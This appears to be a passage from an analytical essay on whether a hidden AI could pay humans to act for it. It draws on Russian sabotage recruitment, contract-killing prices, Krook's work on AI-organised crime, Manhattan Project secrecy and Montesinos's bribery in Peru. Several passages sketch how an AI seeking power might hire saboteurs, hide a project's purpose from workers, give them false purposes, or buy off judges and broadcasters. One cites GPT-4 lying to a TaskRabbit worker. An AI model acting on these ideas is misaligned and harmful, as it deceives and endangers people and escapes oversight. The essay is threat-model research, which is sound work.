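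Security officials call these people *disposable agents*, "agent" in the sense of a spy, because they are hired for a job or two and get no protection afterward. RUSI links the method to the expulsion of Russian diplomats after the invasion, which left Russia with fewer intelligence officers in Europe. Recruiters now find people through messaging apps and pay them mostly in cryptocurrency, which analysts have sometimes traced.

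### What Russia offers and what it pays

RUSI gives several examples of the sums offered. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), an analysis by the think tank GLOBSEC and ICCT, a counterterrorism institute in The Hague, adds two British examples.

| Act | Offer |
|---|---|
| Graffiti | A few dollars |
| Video of vandalism against a mosque | £100 |
| Installing a camera | $400 |
| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 |
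| Setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius | €10,000 |
| Murder | Up to $10,000 |

RUSI gives $10,000 as the price offered for a murder, but describes no killing that anyone carried out for that money. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) reports the same figure. Its journalists posed as an Estonian land surveyor who needed money, and a recruiter on the messaging app Telegram offered him $10,000 "per head" during a short first conversation. The journalists then stopped replying.

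Many people who do the work never get the money they were promised. An 18-year-old convicted of the IKEA fire received a used car instead of €10,000. One source told RUSI that recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer people in Western Europe.

An employer who doesn't expect to use a worker again has little reason to pay. These workers can't easily warn others, because complaining publicly would mean confessing to a crime and many of them are in prison. This may be why Russia can keep finding recruits despite cheating so many.

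A former Polish intelligence officer estimated that money was the main motive in about 95% of Polish cases. Much of RUSI's account comes from a single workshop of officials, researchers and journalists in Warsaw in November 2025, but ICCT reached a similar conclusion from its data on 172 perpetrators. Some of these perpetrators had pro-Russian views, and all except one of that group also wanted the money. Defendants have a reason to play down their politics in court, so both sources may somewhat overstate the role of money.

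### How many jobs, and how many failures

ICCT counted 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including plots that police stopped. RUSI cites a narrower count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which covers arson and serious sabotage. That count rose from two in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that the hiring has continued since.

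Neither count gives a failure rate, because nobody outside Russia knows how many people took a job and did nothing. The number of successes is uncertain too. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, more than twice ICCT's total for all of Europe over four years, but they rarely identified the culprits, and some of the attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia.

Officials think the success rate is low. Indrek Kannik, who runs an Estonian security think tank, told OCCRP that this kind of recruitment was "trash fishing", with few successes but minimal costs. Richard Moore, then the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that the criminals Russia hired were unreliable and usually got caught. Both men come from countries that Russia is attacking, so they have some reason to sound confident.

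Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, found that more than a third of the 145 people in a dataset had taken part in several operations, and more than a quarter had worked in several countries. Officials, however, often describe these people as single-use, and Euronews (2025) reported that their employers discard them after a mission and rarely use them again.

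But a dataset of known saboteurs will overrepresent repeat offenders. Suppose each job carries a 10% chance of arrest. Someone who does one job has a 10% chance of ending up in the data, and someone who does five has a 41% chance. The true share of people whom Russia used more than once could therefore be well below a third.

According to ICCT, about 90% of the saboteurs acted with at least one other person. About half traveled to the target country for the job and left straight afterward, and most of these travelers received only a few hundred euros. About a quarter of all the perpetrators had a criminal record.

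### The London warehouse fire

The case with the fullest public record is a fire at two warehouse units in Leyton, east London, which held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The fire started after 11:30 p.m. on March 20, 2024, according to the judge's sentencing remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025). Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed* gives the same date.

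Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicester, had got in touch online with people working for the Wagner Group, a mercenary organization that the Russian state had taken over in 2023. They offered him money for "missions". Earl passed this one to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who passed it to a friend, Nii Kojo Mensah. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. The man who lit the fire was four steps away from Wagner, and only Earl knew at the time that the job was for Russia.

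The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage. Sixty firefighters attended and people in nearby flats had to leave, but nobody was hurt. Mensah sent Earl live video and soon began asking for his money. Wagner's representatives thought the work was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee.

| Person | What he did | Money | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Organized the fire | Said he received €5,000 | 17 years in custody, 6 on licence |
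| Reeves | Recruited Mensah | Said he was promised £8,000, then told he would get nothing | 12 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Mensah | Recruited the others and filmed | Said he was promised £20,000; no evidence he got it | 9 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Rose | Lit the fire | Not stated | 8 years 10 months in custody, 1 year on licence |
| Asmena | Waited in the car | Not stated | 7 years in custody, 1 on licence |

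A person on licence is out of prison under supervision. Some of these sentences also cover other crimes. Earl's also covers drug dealing and a second plot, Reeves's covers agreeing to take money from a foreign intelligence service, and Rose's covers carrying a knife.

Earl's second plot was to attack a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a Russian critic of Vladimir Putin. Earl had little control over the people he tried to hire for it. Reeves said he was only pretending to go along with the plot. The judge accepted that Reeves might have been trying to get the money he felt he was owed for the fire, though Reeves had also recruited Mensah again. Ashton Evans, a drug dealer in Wales, agreed to do one attack for £25,000, but later told police he had only been pretending so that he could get a refund from Earl on some bad drugs.

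Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, before anyone had carried out the second plot. They arrested Reeves and Mensah within the next ten days, and Rose and Asmena in August. Evans received nine years in custody and one on licence for dealing cocaine and for failing to report what he knew in advance about the warehouse fire.

The pay was low for the risk. If Mensah had been sure of getting his £20,000 and had thought there was only a one-in-four chance of a nine-year prison sentence, he would have been accepting an average of 2.25 years in prison for about £9,000 a year. He probably never made this calculation. He was off work with an injured leg, Asmena was effectively homeless, and Reeves wanted money for ketamine. All of them were between 19 and 22. Penalties can be much lighter elsewhere because, according to RUSI, courts often treat saboteurs as ordinary vandals or arsonists.

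ICCT lists Earl's group among the "believers", people with a clear pro-Russian stance. Earl had praised Russia's invasion in some messages, but the judge thought he might have been playing a role and that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". The label fits the three men at the warehouse even less, since they didn't know who they were working for.

### Violence as a service

Criminal gangs hire people in a similar way. Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses the term *violence as a service* for threats, assaults and killings carried out for a fee, often on instructions received online. Many of the people hired are teenagers. Riehle (2025) explains in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* that the arrangement reduces the risk to the gangs and shields them from the police.

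In April 2025 Europol set up a task force called GRIMM to tackle violence for hire, and 11 countries now take part. Its work led to 280 arrests in the first year, according to Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026). It also identified more than 1,400 people with links to such violence, according to Euronews (2026). These figures don't show what share of hired people were arrested, because Europol doesn't know how many people the gangs hired, and a link to violence could mean anything from ordering a murder to lending someone a car.

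Police arrested 193 people in the first six months, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*. Of these, 84 were recruiters, 63 had carried out or planned to carry out violence, 40 had helped in other ways and six had ordered it.

Police therefore caught more recruiters than attackers, which suggests that recruiting is risky for people the police can reach. Those who order the violence may be safer, though there are presumably fewer of them. Some stay abroad. The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* describes a German wanted on suspicion of directing killings in Germany from another country.

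### What contract killers charge

Research on contract killing goes back further and includes prices. *Contract Killings in Australia* (Mouzos and Venditto, 2003) covers cases from July 1989 to June 2002 with 163 intended victims, 69 of whom were killed.

The price was known in 32 of the failed plots and averaged about A$16,500. The lowest offer was A$500, and ten people offered A$5,000. Mouzos and Venditto could find the payment for only nine of the completed killings, and it ranged from A$2,000 to A$50,000.

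British prices look similar. The University of Brighton's *The British Hitman* describes a study of 27 cases between 1974 and 2013. The average fee was £15,180 and the lowest £200, according to Birmingham City University's *Shadowy World of Britain’s Discount Hitmen Revealed in New Study*. Killers often lived in the same area as their victims, which was one of the most common reasons the killers were caught.

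These prices mostly come from people who got caught. The British researchers found their cases by searching newspapers, as Birmingham City University's *Exposing the British Hitman* explains, so they would have missed killers whom nobody suspected, who might charge far more. The Australian average comes from plots that failed. Some of those prices were agreed with undercover police officers, who didn't need to charge enough to make up for the risk of a life sentence.

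Police operations also raise the apparent failure rate. The Australian study contains 77 failed plots and 66 successful ones, counting each plot once however many victims it had, so 54% failed. In 38 of the failures, police ran a covert operation, typically with an officer posing as the killer, so the plot could no longer succeed. Without the officer, some of the people who wanted a killing would have found a real killer and others would have given up. Leaving out these 38 cases lowers the failure rate to 37%.

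Other omissions make hiring a killer look easier than it is. The study includes failed plots only if they became public through the courts, so it misses cases in which the supposed killer took the money and disappeared, or in which everyone refused and nobody told the police. But it also misses murders that looked like accidents, so the true failure rate could be well above or below 54%.

The study gives stronger evidence about how plots fail. In at least 75 of the 77 failures, the police learned of the plot because someone came forward. Many of these informants were people the plotter had asked to do the killing or to find someone who would.

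Success also varied with who was hiring. When the motive was the end of a relationship, 28 of the 31 intended victims survived, and police solved every case. When it was organized crime, all 15 victims died, and police had solved only three of the killings when the researchers collected their data. Mouzos and Venditto point out that gang members rarely talk to the police, so failed gang plots would be missing from the data. Even so, gangs usually know whom to ask, whereas an AI with no criminal contacts would have to ask around, as an angry husband does.

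### Scattered damage and coordinated plans

Russia has caused a lot of damage cheaply by hiring strangers. If €5,000 was all that Wagner paid for the London fire, the damage cost about 300 times as much as the labor. Ten days later, an arsonist attacked a warehouse in Spain that belonged to one of the companies hit by the London fire.

Neither fire depended on the other, which makes unreliable workers much less of a problem. If an employer orders 20 fires and each has a 60% chance of happening, it can expect 12, and the failures don't undo them. With the same odds, the earlier project, which needed all 20 tasks to succeed, would almost certainly fail. An AI trying to gain power would need some projects of that kind to succeed.

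Russia also benefits from failed attacks. A spokeswoman for Estonia's security service told OCCRP that an attack succeeds if it causes panic, whatever it destroys. RUSI adds that failed attacks use up police time and show Russia how the authorities respond. A clumsy attack that frightens people is therefore worth paying for, at least if the price is low. But an AI that needed a particular machine from a locked building would gain nothing from a burglar who frightened the neighbors and failed to take it.

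Some Russian operations have been more ambitious. In the summer of 2024, parcels sent from Lithuania exploded or caught fire at shipping centers in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham. In November 2025, saboteurs blew up part of a railway line in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the damaged section. Jan Marsalek, a fugitive with ties to Russian intelligence, directed a Bulgarian spy ring in Britain for years.

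But these operations relied on more than strangers who answered an offer. ICCT attributes the parcel plot to Russian military intelligence, and several countries investigated 15 people over it. One of the railway saboteurs had reportedly worked with Russian intelligence before, including on a failed attack in Ukraine. The leader of the Bulgarian ring already knew Marsalek.

Schuurman's analysis of the wider networks fits this pattern. Intelligence officers at the top worked through handlers and other middlemen, who dealt with the people doing the jobs. Four years of investigations in many countries have mostly turned up small groups doing simple work. The public record contains no case of a hidden employer hiring strangers online, forming them into a skilled team and keeping it working for years. Such a team could exist, since the best-run team would be the hardest to discover.

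An AI could do some of the work that Russia gives to middlemen. The recruiter in the Estonian conversation used the name "Privet Bot". OCCRP concluded that a person wrote most of the messages, but a current AI model could have written them. Copies of an AI could hold thousands of such conversations and remember every one. That would make hiring cheaper, but it wouldn't make the people hired more skilled or loyal.

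### What a government adds

The recruiters' safety depends heavily on their being in Russia. Earl dealt with the same Privet Bot account before his arrest in April 2024, and it was still offering money for crimes when the journalists contacted it that July. The London judge noted that no Russian had faced any risk of capture. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a dance teacher living in Russia who recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. A recruiter living in Sweden or Germany could have been among the 84 recruiters arrested through GRIMM.

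Russia and its allies also offer some saboteurs a place to go. The people who attacked the Polish railway left for Belarus right afterward. An AI could buy a saboteur a plane ticket, but it couldn't stop the destination country from sending them back.

Gangs hire people to commit violence without this protection, and some of their leaders have avoided arrest by staying abroad. But gangs have advantages an AI would lack at first, such as existing members, a reputation for punishing people who talk, and regular income from drugs.

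Police can't imprison an AI as they can a human recruiter, but they can seize the servers it runs on and freeze its money once they know where to look. Russia doesn't face that danger. European governments have publicly blamed it for attacks, expelled its diplomats and closed its consulates, and its recruiters have kept working. An AI caught paying for arson would be much easier to shut down, unless it ran on computers the authorities couldn't reach or a government protected it.

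## Hiring people who do not know the purpose of their work

The men who burned the London warehouse didn't know they were working for Russia, but they knew they were committing arson. They faced the same risk of prison and had the same reasons to feel guilty as if they had known who the customer was. An AI would save more money by hiring people who didn't know they were helping with anything harmful.

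People who think money is enough often assume that an AI could divide a harmful project into tasks that look innocent, and pay only ordinary wages because the workers would not know the project's purpose.

### How suspicion affects the price

Let b be the chance, in the hired person's own estimate, that a job is part of a crime. The earlier condition for accepting an offer becomes

q × W ≥ c + b × (p × S + m)

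Someone who suspects nothing has a b of zero and counts only the effort. A little suspicion brings the other costs back. In the earlier example, the expected punishment for a crime was equivalent to a $60,000 loss for the person considering it. A 1% suspicion would add $600 to the $15 of effort an errand takes, if the person thought a court would treat them like anyone else involved.

Unwitting helpers are common. The shipping workers who handled the exploding parcels in 2024 presumably thought they were doing their normal jobs, and their employers charged normal postage. Fraudsters recruit people to forward money or goods, and some recruits think the job is legitimate. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that some workers on RentAHuman may be "unknowing accessories to fraud".

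People can even carry out the final act without understanding it. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with a nerve agent at an airport in Malaysia. Both said they thought they were playing a prank for a video show. Prosecutors said the organizers met the women at the airport and gave them the poison. An AI would have needed someone else to do this. The women spent about two years in custody facing a possible death sentence. Prosecutors then dropped the case against one and let the other plead guilty to a lesser charge.

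### Who is guilty when the hired person didn't know

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines who would be guilty, mostly under English law, if an AI organized a crime by hiring people through gig platforms.

He starts from the *innocent-agent principle*, where "agent" means the person being used, not software. Someone who gets an unwitting person to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves, and the unwitting person generally isn't guilty. In a 16th-century case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She gave some of it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife, who knew nothing about the poison.

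People who don't know every detail of a crime can still be convicted of helping with it. An English court can convict them if they knew the "essential matters" that made it a crime. In 1978 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had guided a car to a pub in Northern Ireland. He knew that the people in it were planning an attack, but not that they would use a bomb. Courts can also convict people who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided finding out, which lawyers call *wilful blindness*.

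Krook's introduction describes three scenarios. In one, a user gives an AI agent a legal goal, such as making money, and the agent breaks the law to achieve it. In another, nobody can identify the user or tell what they wanted. In the third, a user sets up a team of AI agents, and the agents hire people. The body of the paper adds two more scenarios, one in which a user deliberately orders a crime and one in which a group of users has nobody in charge.

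| Scenario | Is the user guilty? | Is the AI's developer guilty? | Is the hired person guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI breaks the law to reach a legal goal | No | No | If they knew |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | If they knew or avoided knowing |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
| A group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | If they knew or avoided knowing |
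| A team of AI agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | If they knew |

When people don't know they are helping to commit a crime, the law normally holds whoever planned it guilty instead. If an AI planned it, the law can't hold the planner guilty, because it doesn't treat software as a person who can intend anything. Krook calls this a *responsibility gap*, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by machines that nobody fully controls.

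Counting the AI as a fourth party, Krook finds 20 possible outcomes. The party is clearly guilty in one, not guilty in nine, and guilty depending on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine not-guilty outcomes are for the AI itself, which nobody expects a court to convict. The scenarios also aren't equally likely.

Krook also writes that people who help with a crime are immune if it never happens. But English law changed in 2008, and someone who helps with a crime they believe will happen can now be guilty even if it doesn't.

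The law's leniency toward ignorant people helps an AI hire cheaply because it lowers p, though not to zero. Krook notes that if the hired people were the only humans the police could identify, the police would have a strong incentive to find a way to hold them responsible. This happened to the two women in Malaysia after the men suspected of organizing the killing left the country.

### Proposals for closing the gap

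Krook rejects punishing the AI itself because a user could start a new copy of a banned AI, and punishing the whole model would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong.

Krook would instead extend *strict liability*, which makes people responsible even if they meant no harm and were not careless. Users and hired people would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for harm to society as a whole, much as companies are for polluting rivers. Users would also commit a crime by knowingly bypassing an AI's safety restrictions. Krook compares a user who releases a dangerous AI agent to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is responsible under British law if it escapes and hurts someone. He also expects courts to develop a duty for hired people to take reasonable care that an AI's orders are legal.

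Readers of Krook's summary, *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, raised several objections. One said that users would almost certainly have to compensate the victims, and that serious carelessness is already a crime in some cases. The law has also long dealt with people who tell an employee to make lots of money and don't ask how. The reader also thought that hired people would usually notice signs of a crime, and that human criminals can already hire people this way but this hasn't caused a huge problem.

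Copies of an AI could supervise far more small jobs at once than human criminals can, so the comparison between them is weaker than it sounds. But the reader is probably right that the gap is much smaller in civil law.

Another reader thought an AI could hardly keep its helpers ignorant by accident, because it would first have to reason about deceiving them. GPT-4 reasoned this way before it lied to the TaskRabbit worker. Someone monitoring an AI's written reasoning might therefore catch the plan before the AI hired anyone, if that writing accurately reflected its actual reasoning.

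Strict liability for hired people would also raise the price of honest work. Suppose one errand in 10,000 served a crime, and the person running it could expect a punishment as bad as losing $60,000. People would want about $6 extra for every errand. An AI seeking unwitting help would have to pay this, but so would a sick person who pays someone to collect a prescription. Limiting the rule to commonly known risks would reduce this cost, but the rule would not cover the tasks that look most innocent.

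### People who would rather not ask

Some people who don't know the purpose of their work suspect something but don't ask. Experiments suggest that there are many of them.

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) is the best-known study. Participants chose between an option that gave them $6 and a stranger $1, and an option that gave each of them $5. When participants could see all these amounts, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, they saw only their own $6 or $5. The $6 option was equally likely to give the stranger $1 or $5, and participants could click a button to find out which for free. 44% didn't click. Among participants who faced the same amounts as in the first version, 38% chose the equal split.

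The samples were small, with 19 people in the first version and 32 in the second, but the finding has held up. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in an experiment where the researchers couldn't link choices to individuals. People therefore weren't avoiding the information just to look good to the researchers. In 2023, Vu and colleagues combined data from more than 6,500 participants. About 40% avoided information that was easy to get, and altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received it.

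Higher pay makes ignorance more attractive. *Inconvenient Truths* (van der Weele, 2014) varied both sides' payoffs in an experiment where people could avoid learning how their choice would affect someone else. They avoided this information more often when behaving fairly would cost them more, but the size of the benefit to the other person made little difference. A hirer who pays well for a slightly odd job may therefore get fewer questions than one who pays badly, at least until the pay itself seems suspicious.

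In *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance* (2021), Serra-Garcia and Szech measured how much money people would give up to stay ignorant. Participants could take money for themselves or choose an envelope that might contain a donation to charity. Most gave up a little money to keep the envelope closed, because turning down a donation they knew was there would have felt worse. But the preference was weak, since small payments for looking reduced the share who stayed ignorant by more than 30 percentage points. Messages about what other people considered right had no significant effect. A gig platform could apply this by offering workers a small bonus to check what a job is for.

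People in these experiments risked nothing by staying ignorant. A courier who doesn't ask about a strange package risks arrest, and wilful blindness is a poor defense. People outside the laboratory will therefore probably be more curious, to protect themselves.

### Half a million people and one secret

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the largest well-documented test of whether people can do dangerous work without knowing its purpose. It employed 125,310 people at its peak (Wellerstein, 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). Because workers left all the time, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or one in every 250 Americans, had worked on it by August 1945. On that estimate, at least 360,000 of them had left before the public heard of the bomb.

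The vast majority of Manhattan Project workers didn't know its aim, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*. In 1945 *Life* magazine estimated that a few dozen people understood the whole project and perhaps another thousand knew it involved atoms. Those figures are probably too low, because the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, had up to a couple of thousand staff. But even if all of them knew the aim, they would make up less than 2% of the peak workforce.

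At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thousands of young women watched dials and turned knobs on machines that separated uranium. They learned rules for keeping the needles in place without knowing what the machines did. Dividing the work this way made it possible to build an atomic bomb mostly with people who didn't know they were building one.

Some information still leaked. The project's official history lists more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached someone unauthorized, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 several ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The worst leaks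 came from people who understood the work, such as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos who gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb's design.

An AI couldn't copy most of what kept the wartime atomic project secret. The government opened workers' mail, asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy and threatened people who talked with ten years in prison. The official history attributed secrecy mainly to patriotism and "loyalty to the fighting men", and strangers working for a hidden employer would have neither motive.

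Workers at Oak Ridge knew there was a secret, so they could guess and gossip about it. An AI would have an advantage if it hired someone who thinks they are collecting an ordinary parcel, because that person has no reason to wonder about the job. But they also have no reason to keep quiet about it, and will answer truthfully if anyone asks.

### What secrecy cost in speed and mistakes

Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, thought that telling workers only what they needed to know made them more efficient. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that an atomic bomb was possible, thought this policy had delayed the bomb by 18 months. Szilard told a Senate committee that scientists couldn't put "2 and 2" together, Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* in December 1945.

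Szilard criticized the secrecy rules, and the 18-month figure was his own guess. His main example was that American scientists should have realized by late 1940 that they could produce enough of the right kind of uranium for a bomb, but learned it from British colleagues in 1941. That happened before the Army took over the project, so it is weak evidence about Groves's factories.

Not knowing the purpose of the work may even have helped with routine tasks. In a weeklong contest at Oak Ridge, the young women produced more than a team of scientists, apparently because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials.

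Work that required judgment suffered more. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that staff at Oak Ridge were preparing to handle purified uranium, but nobody had told them that it could start a deadly nuclear reaction if too much of it came together. When Feynman inspected the plant, he found boxes piled up on both sides of the same wall. An officer wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman refused, arguing that people couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them. The colonel in charge agreed, and the staff then began making their own safety calculations and redesigning the plant.

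Feynman also took over a group of young technicians who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. They had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. Feynman attributes the improvement entirely to the explanation, but the group also had a new boss, since the previous one had become distracted by playing with the machines, and it began running two or three problems at once. The explanation alone therefore doesn't account for the ninefold increase in speed.

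A hidden plan would have the same difficulty with mistakes in its instructions. Suppose a project has 20 tasks that must all succeed, and each task's instructions have a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake. If nobody notices any mistakes, the project succeeds 36% of the time (0.95^20). If the workers know the purpose and catch four out of five mistakes, the chance per task falls to 1% and the project succeeds 82% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how keeping the purpose secret can make a project more likely to fail, even if the secret never leaks.

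An AI could give workers a false purpose instead of none. That would make the job seem less strange, but it could make mistakes worse. A builder who thinks a cold room is for storing wine will make changes that suit wine, and those changes may ruin the room for its real purpose. The AI could forbid changes, but it would then have to notice each problem itself.

### Work that gives itself away

Some tasks reveal their purpose to anyone qualified to do them. Even at Oak Ridge, a few operators who had studied chemistry guessed that they were producing one of the heaviest elements. An AI can hide more from unskilled helpers, but they are less useful to it. The specialists it needs for difficult work are the most likely to recognize a dangerous design, and they may ask questions just to do the job well.

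Sellers of dangerous goods can stop a plan without understanding all of it. European Union law requires sellers of certain chemicals to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. In 2011 a chemical supplier reported a student in Texas who had ordered an ingredient for a bomb, and the freight company that was supposed to deliver it contacted the police separately. Nobody had told either company what the order was for. A court later sentenced the student to life in prison. Dividing a project among many people doesn't remove this obstacle, because someone still has to buy the dangerous item and explain why they want it. But the checks cover only goods that someone has recognized as dangerous, and some sellers check less carefully than others.

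An AI can keep the plan to itself, so it might need far fewer informed people than the Manhattan Project did. But until robots can do the work, a person has to assemble the physical parts and use the result, and that person will often see what it is. The AI would then have to deceive them unusually well, as the organizers of the Malaysian killing apparently did, or pay what they would charge to knowingly commit a crime. That person could also demand more money or call the police after the AI has already paid for everything else.

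## What it cost to buy judges, politicians and broadcasters in Peru

A principal that can't hide a plan might instead pay the people whose job is to stop it. The most detailed record of what this costs comes from Peru, where the intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, members of Congress and television owners in the late 1990s to keep President Alberto Fujimori in power.

Bribery usually leaves little evidence, but Montesinos asked for receipts, drew up contracts and filmed many of his meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) combines these records with testimony and press reports to find out how much he paid judges, politicians and broadcasters from 1998 to 2000. In those years he was mainly trying to get Fujimori a third term, despite the constitution's term limit.

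### The price list

| Who took the money | Usual bribe per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Owners of the three most-watched private channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

A member of Congress officially earned about $4,500 a month, and the same amount again for expenses. The senior judges' bribes were two or three times their salaries. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, got $1.5 million a month, about five times what all the opposition politicians got together. American RadioWorks' *The "Vladivideos"* describes a tape in which Montesinos hands the channel's manager the $1.5 million.

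Some of these figures are uncertain. The judges' receipts add up to only about $100,000 a month, and McMillan and Zoido had to guess that each receipt recorded a monthly payment. They had no receipts for another 26 judges who had reportedly taken bribes, so they assumed plausible amounts.

The television figures don't fully agree either. The paper's text puts Channel 5's bribe at about $500,000 a month, the same as Channel 2's. A table lists a $9 million contract for Channel 5, which would be $1.5 million a month if it ran for six months, as Channel 4's did. The higher figure is more consistent with a monthly total above $3 million. McMillan and Zoido also write that a typical television bribe was about 100 times a politician's. Channel 4's bribe was about 100 times a politician's $15,000, but Channel 2's was only about 33 times that amount.

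Montesinos couldn't have paid for all this from his official budget. By 2000 he could spend about $1.1 million a month of the intelligence service's money without explaining it, and other government agencies gave him another $750,000 in unrecorded cash. These sums wouldn't have covered even the bribes to television channels. He took the rest from state contracts and from his partners in arms deals and other illegal businesses.

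Many people wanted something other than cash. One judge on the national elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an education in the United States for his daughter, and Montesinos added a first-class plane ticket. One opposition congressman changed parties in return for help in the courts, apparently without being paid. The tabloid *El Tío* did charge money, with prices of $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article.

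### Why one channel cost more than the opposition

McMillan and Zoido explain the difference in price mainly by hold-up power. Individual politicians had very little of it, because the plan didn't depend on any one of them.

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos used money or favors to get 12 opposition members to switch parties, and recruited five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. That was only 17 of the 69 opposition members, so if one of them had asked for $100,000 a month, he could have approached somebody else.

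The two extra votes cost no more than about $40,000 a month at the usual prices, a cheap way to ensure that none of the 12 could destroy the majority alone. But one congresswoman got $50,000 a month. Montesinos said she negotiated for about three weeks with advice from her husband, a mayor. McMillan and Zoido think the price was high partly because it bought two politicians.

The courts worked in a similar way. The Supreme Court decided cases by majority, so three of its five judges were enough. In the lower courts, Montesinos could sometimes arrange for a friendly judge to hear a case.

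Television was different because Montesinos needed every widely watched channel. If he bought all but one, the last could still broadcast what the others were hiding. Suppose a briber gains $8 million a month if three channels all stay silent, but nothing if any of them talks. If the briber and the three owners split that equally, each owner gets $2 million. The last owner to sign can demand as much as the first, because the other two contracts are useless without the third.

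Hold-up power alone can't explain the prices, since the channels didn't all get the same amount. The owner of Channel 9, which had a smaller audience, received $50,000 to fire two journalists.

McMillan and Zoido's second explanation is that television helps citizens act together. Someone angry about a rigged election has little reason to protest alone, and may stay at home even if millions are equally angry. People need to know that others know about the fraud and are likely to react. When they see the news on television, they know that many others have seen it too.

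This would explain why Montesinos worried less about newspapers. On one tape he dismisses the respected daily *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached two million people. On another he boasts that an opposition candidate's press conference "never existed" because no television channel had shown it.

### Keeping deals that no court would enforce

Peruvian law doesn't recognize contracts that go against the public interest, so Montesinos's deals had to give both sides a reason to keep them. He usually paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who broke a deal lost the later payments. He also paid some people more than he first offered. One congressman said he would spend $5,000 in a week and asked for $20,000, and Montesinos agreed. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he left people with some profit so they would want to keep dealing with him.

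McMillan and Zoido translate Montesinos's contract with Channel 2, signed in November 1999. Montesinos would pay the channel $500,000 in advance each month. In return, the channel would review its headlines with him every day, and would not interview candidates or show political programs without his approval.

The channel also had to give him a letter of credit for the same $500,000, valid for 30 days, after which he would burn it. A channel that took the money and broke its promise therefore risked having to pay it back. If Montesinos paid late, he would owe a penalty of 1% a day for the first week and 5% a day after that. But the contract called him only "the Contractor", and he kept the only copy, so the owners would have had trouble proving that he owed them anything.

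Each politician who changed parties also signed three papers for Montesinos: a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party and a commitment on their honor. In one such commitment, a congressman promised to take instructions directly from the person holding the document.

Montesinos checked that people did what he paid them to do. His staff transcribed the news around the clock, and he added up how much time each channel gave to each side. He tapped the phones of allies as well as enemies. Twenty-five screens in his office showed pictures from hidden cameras in places such as the presidential palace, Congress and the courts.

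Montesinos's videotapes were evidence that people had taken his money, but they also showed him paying it, so he could threaten to release them only if he was ready to be ruined too. Anyone he had bribed could report him, but only by admitting their own crime. Both sides therefore had a reason to keep quiet. The tapes also protected Montesinos from his employer, Fujimori, who couldn't safely fire someone with recordings that could end his presidency.

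### Owners who refused

Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born businessman with Peruvian citizenship, owned most of Channel 2 before the people who signed that contract took it over. In 1997 the channel reported that the intelligence service had tortured some of its own agents, and that Montesinos earned far more than his government salary. Ivcher later said he had already turned down $19 million for giving the government a veto over the news. Only his own account supports that figure. If it is right, he refused the equivalent of more than three years of the next owners' monthly payments.

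The government then took away his citizenship. Foreigners couldn't own television channels in Peru, and a cooperative judge gave control of Channel 2 to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos.

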